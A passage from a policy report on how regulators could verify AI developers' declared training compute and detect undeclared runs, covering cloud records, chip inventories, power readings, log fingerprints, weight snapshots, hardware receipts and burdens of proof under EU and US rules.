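Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning that it gives useful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They based these ratings on judgement, not tests. They chose methods they thought were cost-effective and could be introduced within about a year, but they judged costs qualitatively and give no price for this audit. To limit the burden, they suggest applying it only to customers in countries where prohibited uses are more likely, and only to those above a certain number of chip-hours per quarter, which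 they do not specify.

One weakness they identify is that a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies. The companies would probably need a shared system for comparing customers, similar to the one banks use to detect fraud. Another weakness is that companies could falsify the records, and comparing two sets of files from the same company might not reveal this. The audit also needs institutions that do not yet exist, since the bureau has no system for accrediting auditors and the online platform for the reports is only a proposal.

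### How large a discrepancy has to be

Records contradict a declaration only if the lowest total they support is above the highest total the declaration allows. The European Commission's margin is 30 per cent, so the declared 9 × 10^24 allows a total of up to 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission says it set the margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training is complete. An estimate from full logs after training should be more accurate, but the Commission's guidelines set no narrower margin for it.

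The number of chip-hours needed to exceed these limits depends on what the authority can prove about utilisation. The figures below assume H100s using 16-bit numbers and include only hours spent on training that counts under the EU rules.

| Lowest utilisation the authority can prove | Chip-hours needed to pass 10^25 FLOP | Chip-hours needed to pass 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the bottom of the usual range | 14.0 million | 16.4 million |
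| 30% | 9.4 million | 11.0 million |
| 45% | 6.2 million | 7.3 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 6.6 million |

If chip readings proved that utilisation was at least 45 per cent across the 7.2 million chip-hours of the 30-day reservation, and all those hours went to training that counts towards the threshold, the total would be at least 1.15 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The model would be above the threshold, but the developer's estimate would still be just within the permitted margin.

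A developer that used too few chip-hours cannot have reached a given compute threshold, whatever the utilisation, but the minimum depends on the number format. At full speed, H100s need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, and about 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers.

An authority with independent invoices and measured utilisation can reasonably ask for an explanation when the gap is much smaller than the tenfold threshold Erben and colleagues propose for comparing a developer's own two estimates.

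The developer's own files can contradict a declaration at an even smaller gap, because the 30 per cent margin covers only estimates that reflect the developer's best judgement. Suppose an internal report from before the declaration put the cumulative total at 1.1 × 10^25, but the developer declared 9 × 10^24. The difference is 22 per cent of the declared figure, but the margin would not cover it unless the developer had found a mistake in the report.

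## Finding training runs that nobody declared

For an undeclared run, the authority has no figure to test, no dates and perhaps not even a company name, so it has to start its search from the chips. It has to show that the chips it knows about had too little time left for a run above the threshold, and that it has found every other large group of chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for the use of known AI data centres from checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The working paper, written for the research organisation RAND, concerns rival states that may cheat and training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. The 21-day run in the opening case would be too short to qualify.

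The EU faces a narrower question, which Erben and colleagues describe as whether anyone with enough computing has put a model on the EU market without notifying the authority. The AI Office can therefore start from the models on the market as well as from the chips. They add that few companies have clusters large enough to cross the threshold, which keeps the list of candidates short.

### Accounting by subtraction

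The developer in the opening case could use subtraction to clear its own reservation. An authority can apply the same method to a whole data centre and ask whether an undeclared run would fit into the hours left over:

Unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours in the period) − verified jobs − verified idle time

Baker and colleagues describe one version in which inspectors check the declared jobs, partly by re-running samples of them. The inspectors then test whether these jobs add up to the total compute they expect from sensors such as power meters.

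Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s and the authority examines 100 days, or 48 million chip-hours. Chip readings show that the chips were idle for 10 per cent of that time, or 4.8 million chip-hours. Job logs that match the invoices account for another 40 million, leaving 3.2 million unexplained. At 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, the chips would perform 6.8 × 10^24 16-bit operations in that time. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 4.7 million chip-hours, so it would not fit in the unexplained time.

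However, the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change the answer. The table shows what happens if the authority has overestimated the verified and idle hours.

| Overestimate | True remainder (chip-hours) | Compute at 60% utilisation (FLOP) | Room for 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 million | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 2% | 4.1 million | 8.8 × 10^24 | No |
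| 5% | 5.4 million | 1.16 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 10% | 7.7 million | 1.64 × 10^25 | Yes |

The authority can rule out a run in this example only if its error is below about 3.3 per cent. It also needs to know which number format the chips used. With 8-bit numbers, 2.3 million chip-hours would be enough for 10^25 operations, so the remainder could include a run even if the error were zero.

The method works less well for larger fleets. Over the same 100 days, the 350,000 H100s that Meta said it was acquiring would provide 840 million chip-hours, and a run at the EU threshold would use less than 0.6 per cent of them. Few companies could account for their chips that precisely. A run at the 10^26 threshold in California and New York would use about 5.6 per cent, which would be more realistic to detect.

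A large remainder does not prove there was an undeclared run, since the missing hours may be maintenance, crashed jobs or poor bookkeeping. The calculation is also affected by the best utilisation a given cluster could achieve on a given job, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an open research problem. The 60 per cent figure used here comes from past training runs, and an unusually efficient developer might exceed it.

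### Joining records across customers and providers

Subtraction is easiest when one company operates all the chips. Suppose instead that the developer in the opening case produces an invoice for 5.1 million chip-hours, which fits its declared 9 × 10^24 operations, but a subsidiary has rented another million chip-hours from a second provider and used them to continue training the same model. At the Commission's assumed speed, the extra hours add 1.8 × 10^24 operations and bring the model to about 1.09 × 10^25. Both providers have accurate records, but neither can tell from its own records that the model has crossed the threshold.

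In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) define compute structuring as a developer splitting or modifying its computing work to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking, where structuring means dividing a large payment so that each part stays below a reporting limit. A developer might divide its training into successive or simultaneous jobs, or disguise it as another kind of work.

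Seferis and Fist propose a detection method with two steps. In the first, the provider measures each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. It labels the job as training if all three exceed set limits or the customer says it is training. If only one or two exceed the limits, the job counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because a single job may be part of a larger training run. They suggest a limit of 10^24 for a law that applies at 10^26 operations. The same ratio would give 10^23 for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

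The second step adds up each customer's suspected training jobs, including simultaneous ones if they exchanged large amounts of data, as well as successive ones. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, somebody inspects the customer's work.

This second step depends on combining providers' records, so providers would have to identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist say such reporting exists only in part. To protect privacy, they suggest using customer identifiers instead of names. That would work only if every provider gave the same customer the same identifier and linked subsidiaries to their parent companies. Without that link, the extra million chip-hours in the example would appear to belong to an unrelated customer.

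Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on usage data. They reason that dividing a training run into successive jobs leaves its total computing unchanged, and that a developer disguising a job can add misleading activity but cannot reduce the computing that training requires. They conclude that the method also catches simultaneous jobs, unless the parts can train with almost no communication. When they wrote, experiments with such training had used four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters, and Seferis and Fist doubted that it would work for the largest models. They report no detection rate or false-alarm count, so "likely feasible" in their paper's title is their judgement.

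False alarms could be a serious problem at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on computing speed so low that a developer staying under it would need three to four years to train a leading model. About 210 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation can perform 10^25 operations in three years, so the method would flag any customer that ran suspected training jobs on more chips than that. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect that very few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford a few hundred chips.

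The method was designed for jobs that are running or about to start. An authority could probably apply much of it to old records, since the method needs only totals for each job. Simultaneous jobs would be hardest to reconstruct, because records of data moving between two providers may be gone or may never have existed.

### Chips outside any provider's books

To find developers that train on their own chips, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners. The map would draw on public announcements, mandatory reports and chip sellers' disclosures of large sales. As with cloud records, a European authority would need help from other governments to complete it.

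In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite data that suggest how complete such a map could be today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It looked only for large data centres, and located those housing about 15 per cent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

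If the missing chips were all H100s working on one run, they would perform 10^25 operations in less than six hours. They are probably spread among many small owners, who could not easily combine them. Still, an inventory with a gap of this size cannot rule out an undeclared run at the EU threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a much stricter inventory. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China lead a coalition of states that limits training as follows:

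- Training runs above 10^24 operations are banned.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement is banned above 10^23 operations.

The model in the opening case would be illegal under these rules, even if its developer had declared it correctly. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

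The agreement's rules on chips are more relevant to checking declarations. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find these groups, move them to declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their network connections and, where available, their serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

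Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because such a group would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, even with 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, and about 20 years to reach the EU threshold. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* extended the definition to also cover groups of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because a model could be trained across many small sites.

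With a register like this, an authority could look up how many chips a company had in any quarter it covers and use that as the starting figure for subtraction. To find out who had which chips before the register began, in July 2025 for example, the authority would still need sales records, export files and whatever the owners had kept.

Employees may know about a run that appears in no inventory. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure they would work, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues describe a programme that would cover employees of both cloud companies and developers. If an employee reported the site and month of a run, the authority would know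 whose records to request first.

### What power readings can show

Electricity use can help an authority find an unlisted data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, day and night. An electricity company would notice a load of that size, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Smaller sites are harder to pick out. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need to reach the EU threshold at the Commission's assumed speed.

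| H100s at the site | Continuous power | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Can outsiders find it, if nobody is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 23 days | Mostly, chiefly from satellite images of its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 months | Much harder, because hospitals and hotels have similar cooling equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 6 years | Hardly, because it has no distinctive outside features |

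The 10,000-chip limit rests on a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all the smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot fully rule out even a 100,000-chip site if its operator is actively hiding it. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail.

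An authority that knows about a site may still be unable to calculate its computing from its electricity use, because the same meter reading can correspond to very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on the A100, the chip NVIDIA sold before the H100. The energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data.

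They calculated how much undeclared computing a trusted meter could fail to exclude. One limit comes from energy:

Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The other limit is capacity, since hidden work has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller of the two limits applies. Kimpson and colleagues express that limit as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format.

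The last column below applies these shares to the opening case, where 10,000 H100s running at full speed for 30 days could perform 2.56 × 10^25 operations. The results only illustrate the scale, because H100s may behave differently.

| What the inspector knows, besides the total energy | Hidden share the meter cannot exclude | In the opening case (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | Between 0.41 and 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 |
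| Also the energy cost of that work, from re-running it under matching conditions | 0.34 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles the AI workloads they measured | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that the chips were in active use throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The 0.41 comes from a demonstration in which two runs used the same energy but did very different amounts of computing. The other figures are upper limits, and those below the first row depend on conditions that are hard to meet. To re-run the work under matching conditions, the inspector has to know the original chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing it is ready for use. They tested individual chips, relied on the chips' own energy counters, and have no result for a whole data centre.

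Even the best result would be uncertain by more than the 10^24 operations between the declared figure and the EU threshold. This is a problem for compute accounting that takes its expected total from power meters. Old meter readings are more useful for choosing which sites to ask about and for confirming that a site was switched off.

### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium production

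Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between a declaration's correctness and its completeness, and they have had to check completeness years after the event. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Later that year it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material, and the agency's member states asked it to verify that the list was complete. Since the 1970s, South Africa had operated a pilot plant near Pretoria that produced highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons, without international inspection. In March 1993, while the IAEA was still checking, President de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

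The inspectors had to find out whether the plant had made more uranium than South Africa had declared. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste with less, but the total does not change:

Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste and losses

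The inspectors used the plant's operating records to reconstruct what had gone in and what had come out. They could then compare the amount of weapons-grade material the plant could have produced with the amount South Africa declared.

At first some uranium-235 appeared to be missing. This kind of balance is as sensitive to small errors as subtracting chip-hours is. For example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 250 tonnes of waste amounts to 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. After further analysis, the agency concluded in 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. It found no sign that the list was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued. It did not claim to prove that nothing was missing, and it had warned in 1992 that completeness is inherently hard to verify in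 a country with a long-running nuclear programme.

South Africa's cooperation was essential. The government had given up its nuclear weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, so it opened old records, let inspectors visit sites it had not listed, and made former staff available for questions. A developer that has hidden a training run would want to withhold this kind of help.

The comparison with computing also fails because uranium leaves physical evidence. The inspectors could check the old records against measurements of the stored product and waste. An H100 that trained a model for a month in 2025 is almost indistinguishable from one that stood idle, and the finished model is a file that its owner can delete. South Africa's enrichment plants were also few and known, and the pilot plant's records went back more than a decade. An authority looking for an undeclared training run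 may have to consider hundreds of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Many of these data centres' detailed usage records will have expired within months.

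## Testing whether the stored records are genuine

Even if the records of a training run survive, the authority still has to check whether they are genuine. Suppose the job-scheduler log for the 30-day reservation in the opening case shows 21 days of training and nine days of safety evaluations, which do not count toward the total. If three of those nine days were really training, the total would be about 1.03 × 10^25 operations at the Commission's assumed speed, above the threshold. Staff could have edited the log after the AI Office's first letter, or given the jobs false names while they were running. Ordinary safeguards work well against later edits, but much less well against entries that were false from the start.

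### Copies, reconciliation and fingerprints

The simplest safeguard is to keep an independent copy of the records where the developer's administrators cannot access it. If an auditor receives the scheduler log every day, the developer cannot later change its own version without creating a mismatch.

Reconciliation means comparing records that different parties made for different purposes. In the opening case, the hours in the scheduler log should add up to the 7.2 million chip-hours on the invoice, and the jobs should fall within the dates in the provider's allocation log. If the developer had deleted a five-day job from its log, the invoice would include 1.2 million chip-hours missing from the log. But if it had only renamed a training job as an evaluation, every total would still match. To detect the renaming, an investigator would need readings of chip activity, many of which expire within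 months.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the contents. A developer can give an auditor or regulator the fingerprint of a log on the day it makes the log, and keep the log secret. If the developer hands over the log a year later, the auditor recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches the original. If each new entry also includes the fingerprint of the one before, the log is tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can remove or insert an entry without causing a mismatch between fingerprints.

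A matching fingerprint proves that the record has not changed since the developer lodged the fingerprint, but not that the record was true when written. If an employee named a training job "safety evaluation" and the company lodged the record's fingerprint that evening, the fingerprint would still match a year later. Early lodging does make lying riskier, because the developer must choose a false version before knowing what investigators will ask or which other records they will have.

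### Shavit's snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to compare a developer's account with what the chips computed. It relies on a model's weights, the values of its parameters. At any moment these depend on all the training up to then, so a copy of them is evidence of the run that produced it. The check has four steps:

1. **The chips save snapshots.** At random moments, the firmware (software built into the chip) briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It stores a fingerprint of this copy on the chip, where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.
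2. **The developer keeps a training transcript.** This contains the code, the settings, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. At first the developer hands over only fingerprints of these files.
3. **Inspectors sample chips.** They pick chips at random from a register of owners, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They can visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site.
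4. **A trusted computer repeats part of the run.** For every snapshot found, the developer has to supply the matching transcript. A cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next training steps and compares the result with the snapshot or the following checkpoint. The inspectors learn whether they match without seeing the data or the model.

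A genuine transcript shows the model's size and the number of training tokens, so the inspectors can calculate training compute with the architecture method. The snapshots would also help with the disputed nine days in the opening case. A model's weights don't change during an evaluation, so if they changed between snapshots, that would point to training, and the developer would need a transcript to explain the changes.

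Physical inspection is necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. A harder problem is that the same chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and the system could not verify what they ran.

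### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can test a sample instead of repeating the whole run. If a share f of the records is false and an inspector checks k of them at random, the probability of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the records are false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a genuine one. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 10 per cent are false, 29 checks give the same chance, and if 0.1 per cent are false, it takes about 3,000. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks.

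The formula assumes that the inspector recognises any false record they check, and that the developer cannot predict which records the inspector will choose. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) meets the second condition by selecting records with a random value generated only after the developer has submitted its fingerprints.

The false records also have to be among those the inspector can choose from. If the developer has deleted a job, checking every remaining job will not reveal it. Sampling chips solves this problem, because a chip used in a hidden run can carry a snapshot of that run even if the developer never mentions it.

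Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. A training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days at full speed. If the company owns 100,000 H100s and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from the run. Inspecting about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year, would give a 90 per cent chance of finding such a snapshot. If there were 10 million chips, inspectors would need to examine about 77,000 a year for the same chance.

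These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot saved before the run passes the limit does not show a violation. A run that ended at 1.03 × 10^25 operations would spend only its last 3 per cent above the EU threshold. Inspectors would probably find no snapshot from that part of the run, so they would have to rely on the transcript.

### What it costs to store and repeat a run

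The system adds ongoing overhead by pausing the chips, storing the transcripts and repeating parts of the training. Shavit expects this overhead to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute and notes that one checkpoint may need terabytes of storage, but gives no total. The total matters because developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent.

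A rough calculation for the opening case suggests that storage alone would be affordable for a year or two. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint from which training can restart takes about 1.2 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes per parameter. Saving one every hour for 21 days produces 504 checkpoints, or about 600 terabytes. Storing them costs about $145,000 a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. Renting the chips for those 21 days costs about $10 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, so a year of storage adds about 1.4 per cent. Storage for ten years, the period for which some developers must keep their EU documentation, would add about 14 per cent, or less with cheaper archive storage.

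Saving checkpoints less often reduces the amount of data the developer must store, but each check then takes more computing. With hourly checkpoints, repeating 29 segments takes about 6 per cent of the original computing. With a checkpoint every minute, an inspector could repeat 300 segments using 1 per cent, but the developer would have to store 60 times as much data.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. After each pass through the training data, the developer lodges one combined fingerprint for all the checkpoints from that pass, learns which segments the verifier wants, and deletes the checkpoints it no longer needs. Revealing the selection after each pass weakens the guarantee, because the formula requires it to stay secret until the developer has lodged fingerprints for the whole run. They tested the method only on models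 with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and the model in the opening case would be at least 200,000 times larger.

### How a developer could fake a transcript

Repeating a stretch of training normally gives slightly different weights, because small rounding differences build up. The check therefore has to accept any result that is close enough, and a forger can exploit that margin. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, notes that exploiting the margin becomes easier as the repeated stretches get longer. It also says that exact repetition is difficult to use in training systems optimised for speed, and that mathematical proofs of the whole computation still take too much computing power for routine large-scale training.

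Shavit built the transcript check on an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning, which lets a developer prove that it trained a particular model. Other researchers found ways to forge records that passed the original test. Regulators face a harder problem, because the developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit left a provably secure method to future research.

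A developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights at which the last one ended. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that they can regenerate from a short code. The developer can also lodge fingerprints of its data and settings before training, so that it cannot tailor them to match a snapshot that does not exist yet.

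Lodging the data in advance does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Baker and colleagues note that methods relying on a randomised data order have the same difficulty. They also list forgeries that join records of different jobs or add or remove training data, and report that researchers have done only limited testing of the defences.

Two papers from late 2026 tested newer versions of the idea, both aimed mainly at scientific fraud. Nguyen and colleagues found that statistical tests could not distinguish an invented run from an honest one if the forger copied genuine statistics, but repeating segments of the training caught such runs. Their full method wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. It also cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison.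 A regulator could hardly afford that for a frontier model.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that avoids a second full run. It adds a fingerprint of the weights to a signed chain at every training step, and occasionally repeats a step while training continues. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The added time is close to the 20 per cent overhead that Shavit thought developers would resist. The practical version also assumes that developers cannot alter or imitate a disguised program running on their own machines, but a well-funded company might be able to.

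### Signed usage receipts from the hardware

Signed readings from the chips would give an authority a usage record that the developer did not write. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could produce them. Meters inside the chip record its activity, ideally in a protected area, and the chip signs the readings with its own secret key. The verifier receives the matching public key before the measurements begin and can use it to confirm which chip a reading came from and that nobody has changed it since.

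The signature does not prove that the meter was accurate. If someone had tampered with the meter, the chip would sign a false reading. The signature also does not prove that the developer submitted readings from every data centre it used.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes receipts that follow the computation from chip to chip. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to an intermediate result, the second processors issue a receipt for X + Y + Z and pass it on with the result. When training ends, the receipts show how many operations contributed to the finished weights. The developer could use them to prove that the total was below 10^25 operations without revealing the exact number.

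In the opening case, such receipts would largely settle the dispute over the nine days, because evaluations do not contribute to the weights. The authority would probably still have to adjust the total for repeated calculations and private synthetic data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide computation in what it presents as training data, but they expect this problem can be solved. They describe their mechanisms as rough sketches and think early versions would still need occasional physical inspections.

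### Exact repetition of inference

Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question or carry out a safety evaluation. Repeating it can also give slightly different results, because chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that these differences are usually predictable. With unmodified software on NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave identical results when these conditions stayed the same:

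- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, including their number format;
- the way the model was divided among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together.

In one test, ten repetitions on each of seven NVIDIA products showed no differences. In other tests, results differed only for certain compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

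Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so that an inspector would not need the same hardware. In one test of an A100, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values compared. On the H100, it matched NVIDIA's standard software for texts of 250 tokens or more, but for a 100-token text it got 37.9 per cent of the values wrong in one calculation.

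Checking a sample of records would take little computation. If a developer had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the arithmetic for those checks would occupy about three server processors for a day. Cankaya expects that imitating the chips' rounding would multiply this processor time by at least ten.

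The experiments did not cover training, which involves extra calculations that more often add numbers in an unpredictable order. Some software avoids this, but a developer would have to use it during the run. Exact repetition could still help with the disputed evaluations in the opening case. If the developer had saved the questions and answers, an inspector could confirm that the model produced them and estimate from the amount of text whether they account for 2.16 million chip-hours. The inspector could not prove when the developer generated the answers unless the developer had lodged a fingerprint of them at the time.

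### What works on today's chips

| Method | Possible on chips already in use? | What must exist from the time of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of logs | Yes | Fingerprints lodged with an outsider |
| Repeating parts of the training | Yes, but untested against determined cheating at frontier scale | Checkpoints, code, settings and data in order |
| Exact repetition of inference | Yes, on the NVIDIA chips tested | Inputs, outputs, weights and the conditions listed above |
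| Signed readings from single chips | Partly, through firmware and existing security features | A working meter and a key the verifier already has |
| Snapshots of weights | Only on chips with suitable security features, after a firmware change | Snapshots and a matching transcript |
| Receipts that follow a run across chips | No, they need sealed enclosures and extra processors | A receipt from every chip involved |

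O'Gara and colleagues note that some hardware-based checks may need only new firmware or drivers, because chips such as the H100 already have a protected mode. But in April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that this mode did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, so it could not have covered a run on 10,000 H100s. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence could not verify such a run either, because it does not cryptographically check the H100s it takes readings from.

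*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates hardware-based verification as a near-term option when it builds on existing protected hardware, but says the approach needs more research before it could withstand serious attempts to cheat. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the sealed enclosure in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

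### Runs completed before the system was installed

Neither snapshots nor hardware receipts can help with a run that finished before the chips could produce them. If the developer in the opening case lodged fingerprints of its 2025 logs in September 2026, the fingerprints would prove only that the logs had not changed after that date, and the developer would already have had 14 months to alter them.

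Only one of the methods here, repeating parts of the training, could still test the old run itself. If the developer kept the checkpoints it saved in case of hardware failures, along with the code and the data order, an authority could have some segments of the run repeated even though nobody had planned for an inspection.

If the developer published the model's weights in September 2025, outsiders may have downloaded copies that it can no longer change, so the transcript has to end with those weights. If the developer cut a stretch out of the middle to make the run look shorter, the recorded training could not reproduce the jump between the checkpoints on either side. If it cut the beginning, the supposed starting weights would already show signs of training. It could try to invent a replacement for the missing part, but no one has established how difficult that would be.

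Even a genuine transcript would not cover the generation of private synthetic data, for which the authority would need separate records.

Old evaluations can be repeated exactly only if the developer saved the necessary details. It may still have the weights and software versions, but it had little reason in 2025 to record the batch size at every step. If it deleted the checkpoints after release to save storage, the authority can only compare the remaining logs with invoices and other outside records. The outcome may then depend on which side has to prove its case.

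## Presumptions and reversed burdens of proof

An authority that accuses a company of breaking the law normally has to prove it, which favours the company when records are missing. In the opening case, the AI Office might have only the declared 9 × 10^24 operations and an invoice for the 30-day reservation, and the invoice is compatible with anything from about 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer that had under-declared its compute would therefore gain from deleting its logs.

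Lawmakers can move part of the burden of proof to the company. Under the EU AI Act, a model whose training compute passes a threshold is presumed to be highly capable unless the company shows otherwise. Under the US chip rule of November 2026, missing information about a data centre's customers creates a presumption that the chip supplier knew of a restricted use. A law could also require a company to prove from the outset that it complied.

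### The EU presumption of high-impact capabilities

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

Article 52 lets the developer rebut the presumption by submitting, with its notification, arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might present test results showing that its model, trained on poor data, performs far below the leading ones. The arguments have to be "sufficiently substantiated", and if the Commission rejects them, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 does not suspend the developer's duties while the Commission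 decides.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof about the model's capabilities, but not about the compute figure. In the opening case, the AI Office would first have to prove that the model had passed 10^25 operations, which is the point in dispute. The developer would only then have to argue that its model was less capable than presumed. It might struggle to do so if the AI Office had become suspicious because the model performed unusually well.

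The Commission could also impose the stricter duties without knowing the compute total. It may place a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. One criterion, the model's impact on the EU market, is presumed to be met once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. To fine the developer for a false declaration, the Commission would still have to show that the developer gave wrong information intentionally or negligently.

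### The US rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but they appeared free to rent them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or five racks of NVIDIA's newer GB200. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced, would have let each customer receive more than twice this threshold in a year without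 a licence.

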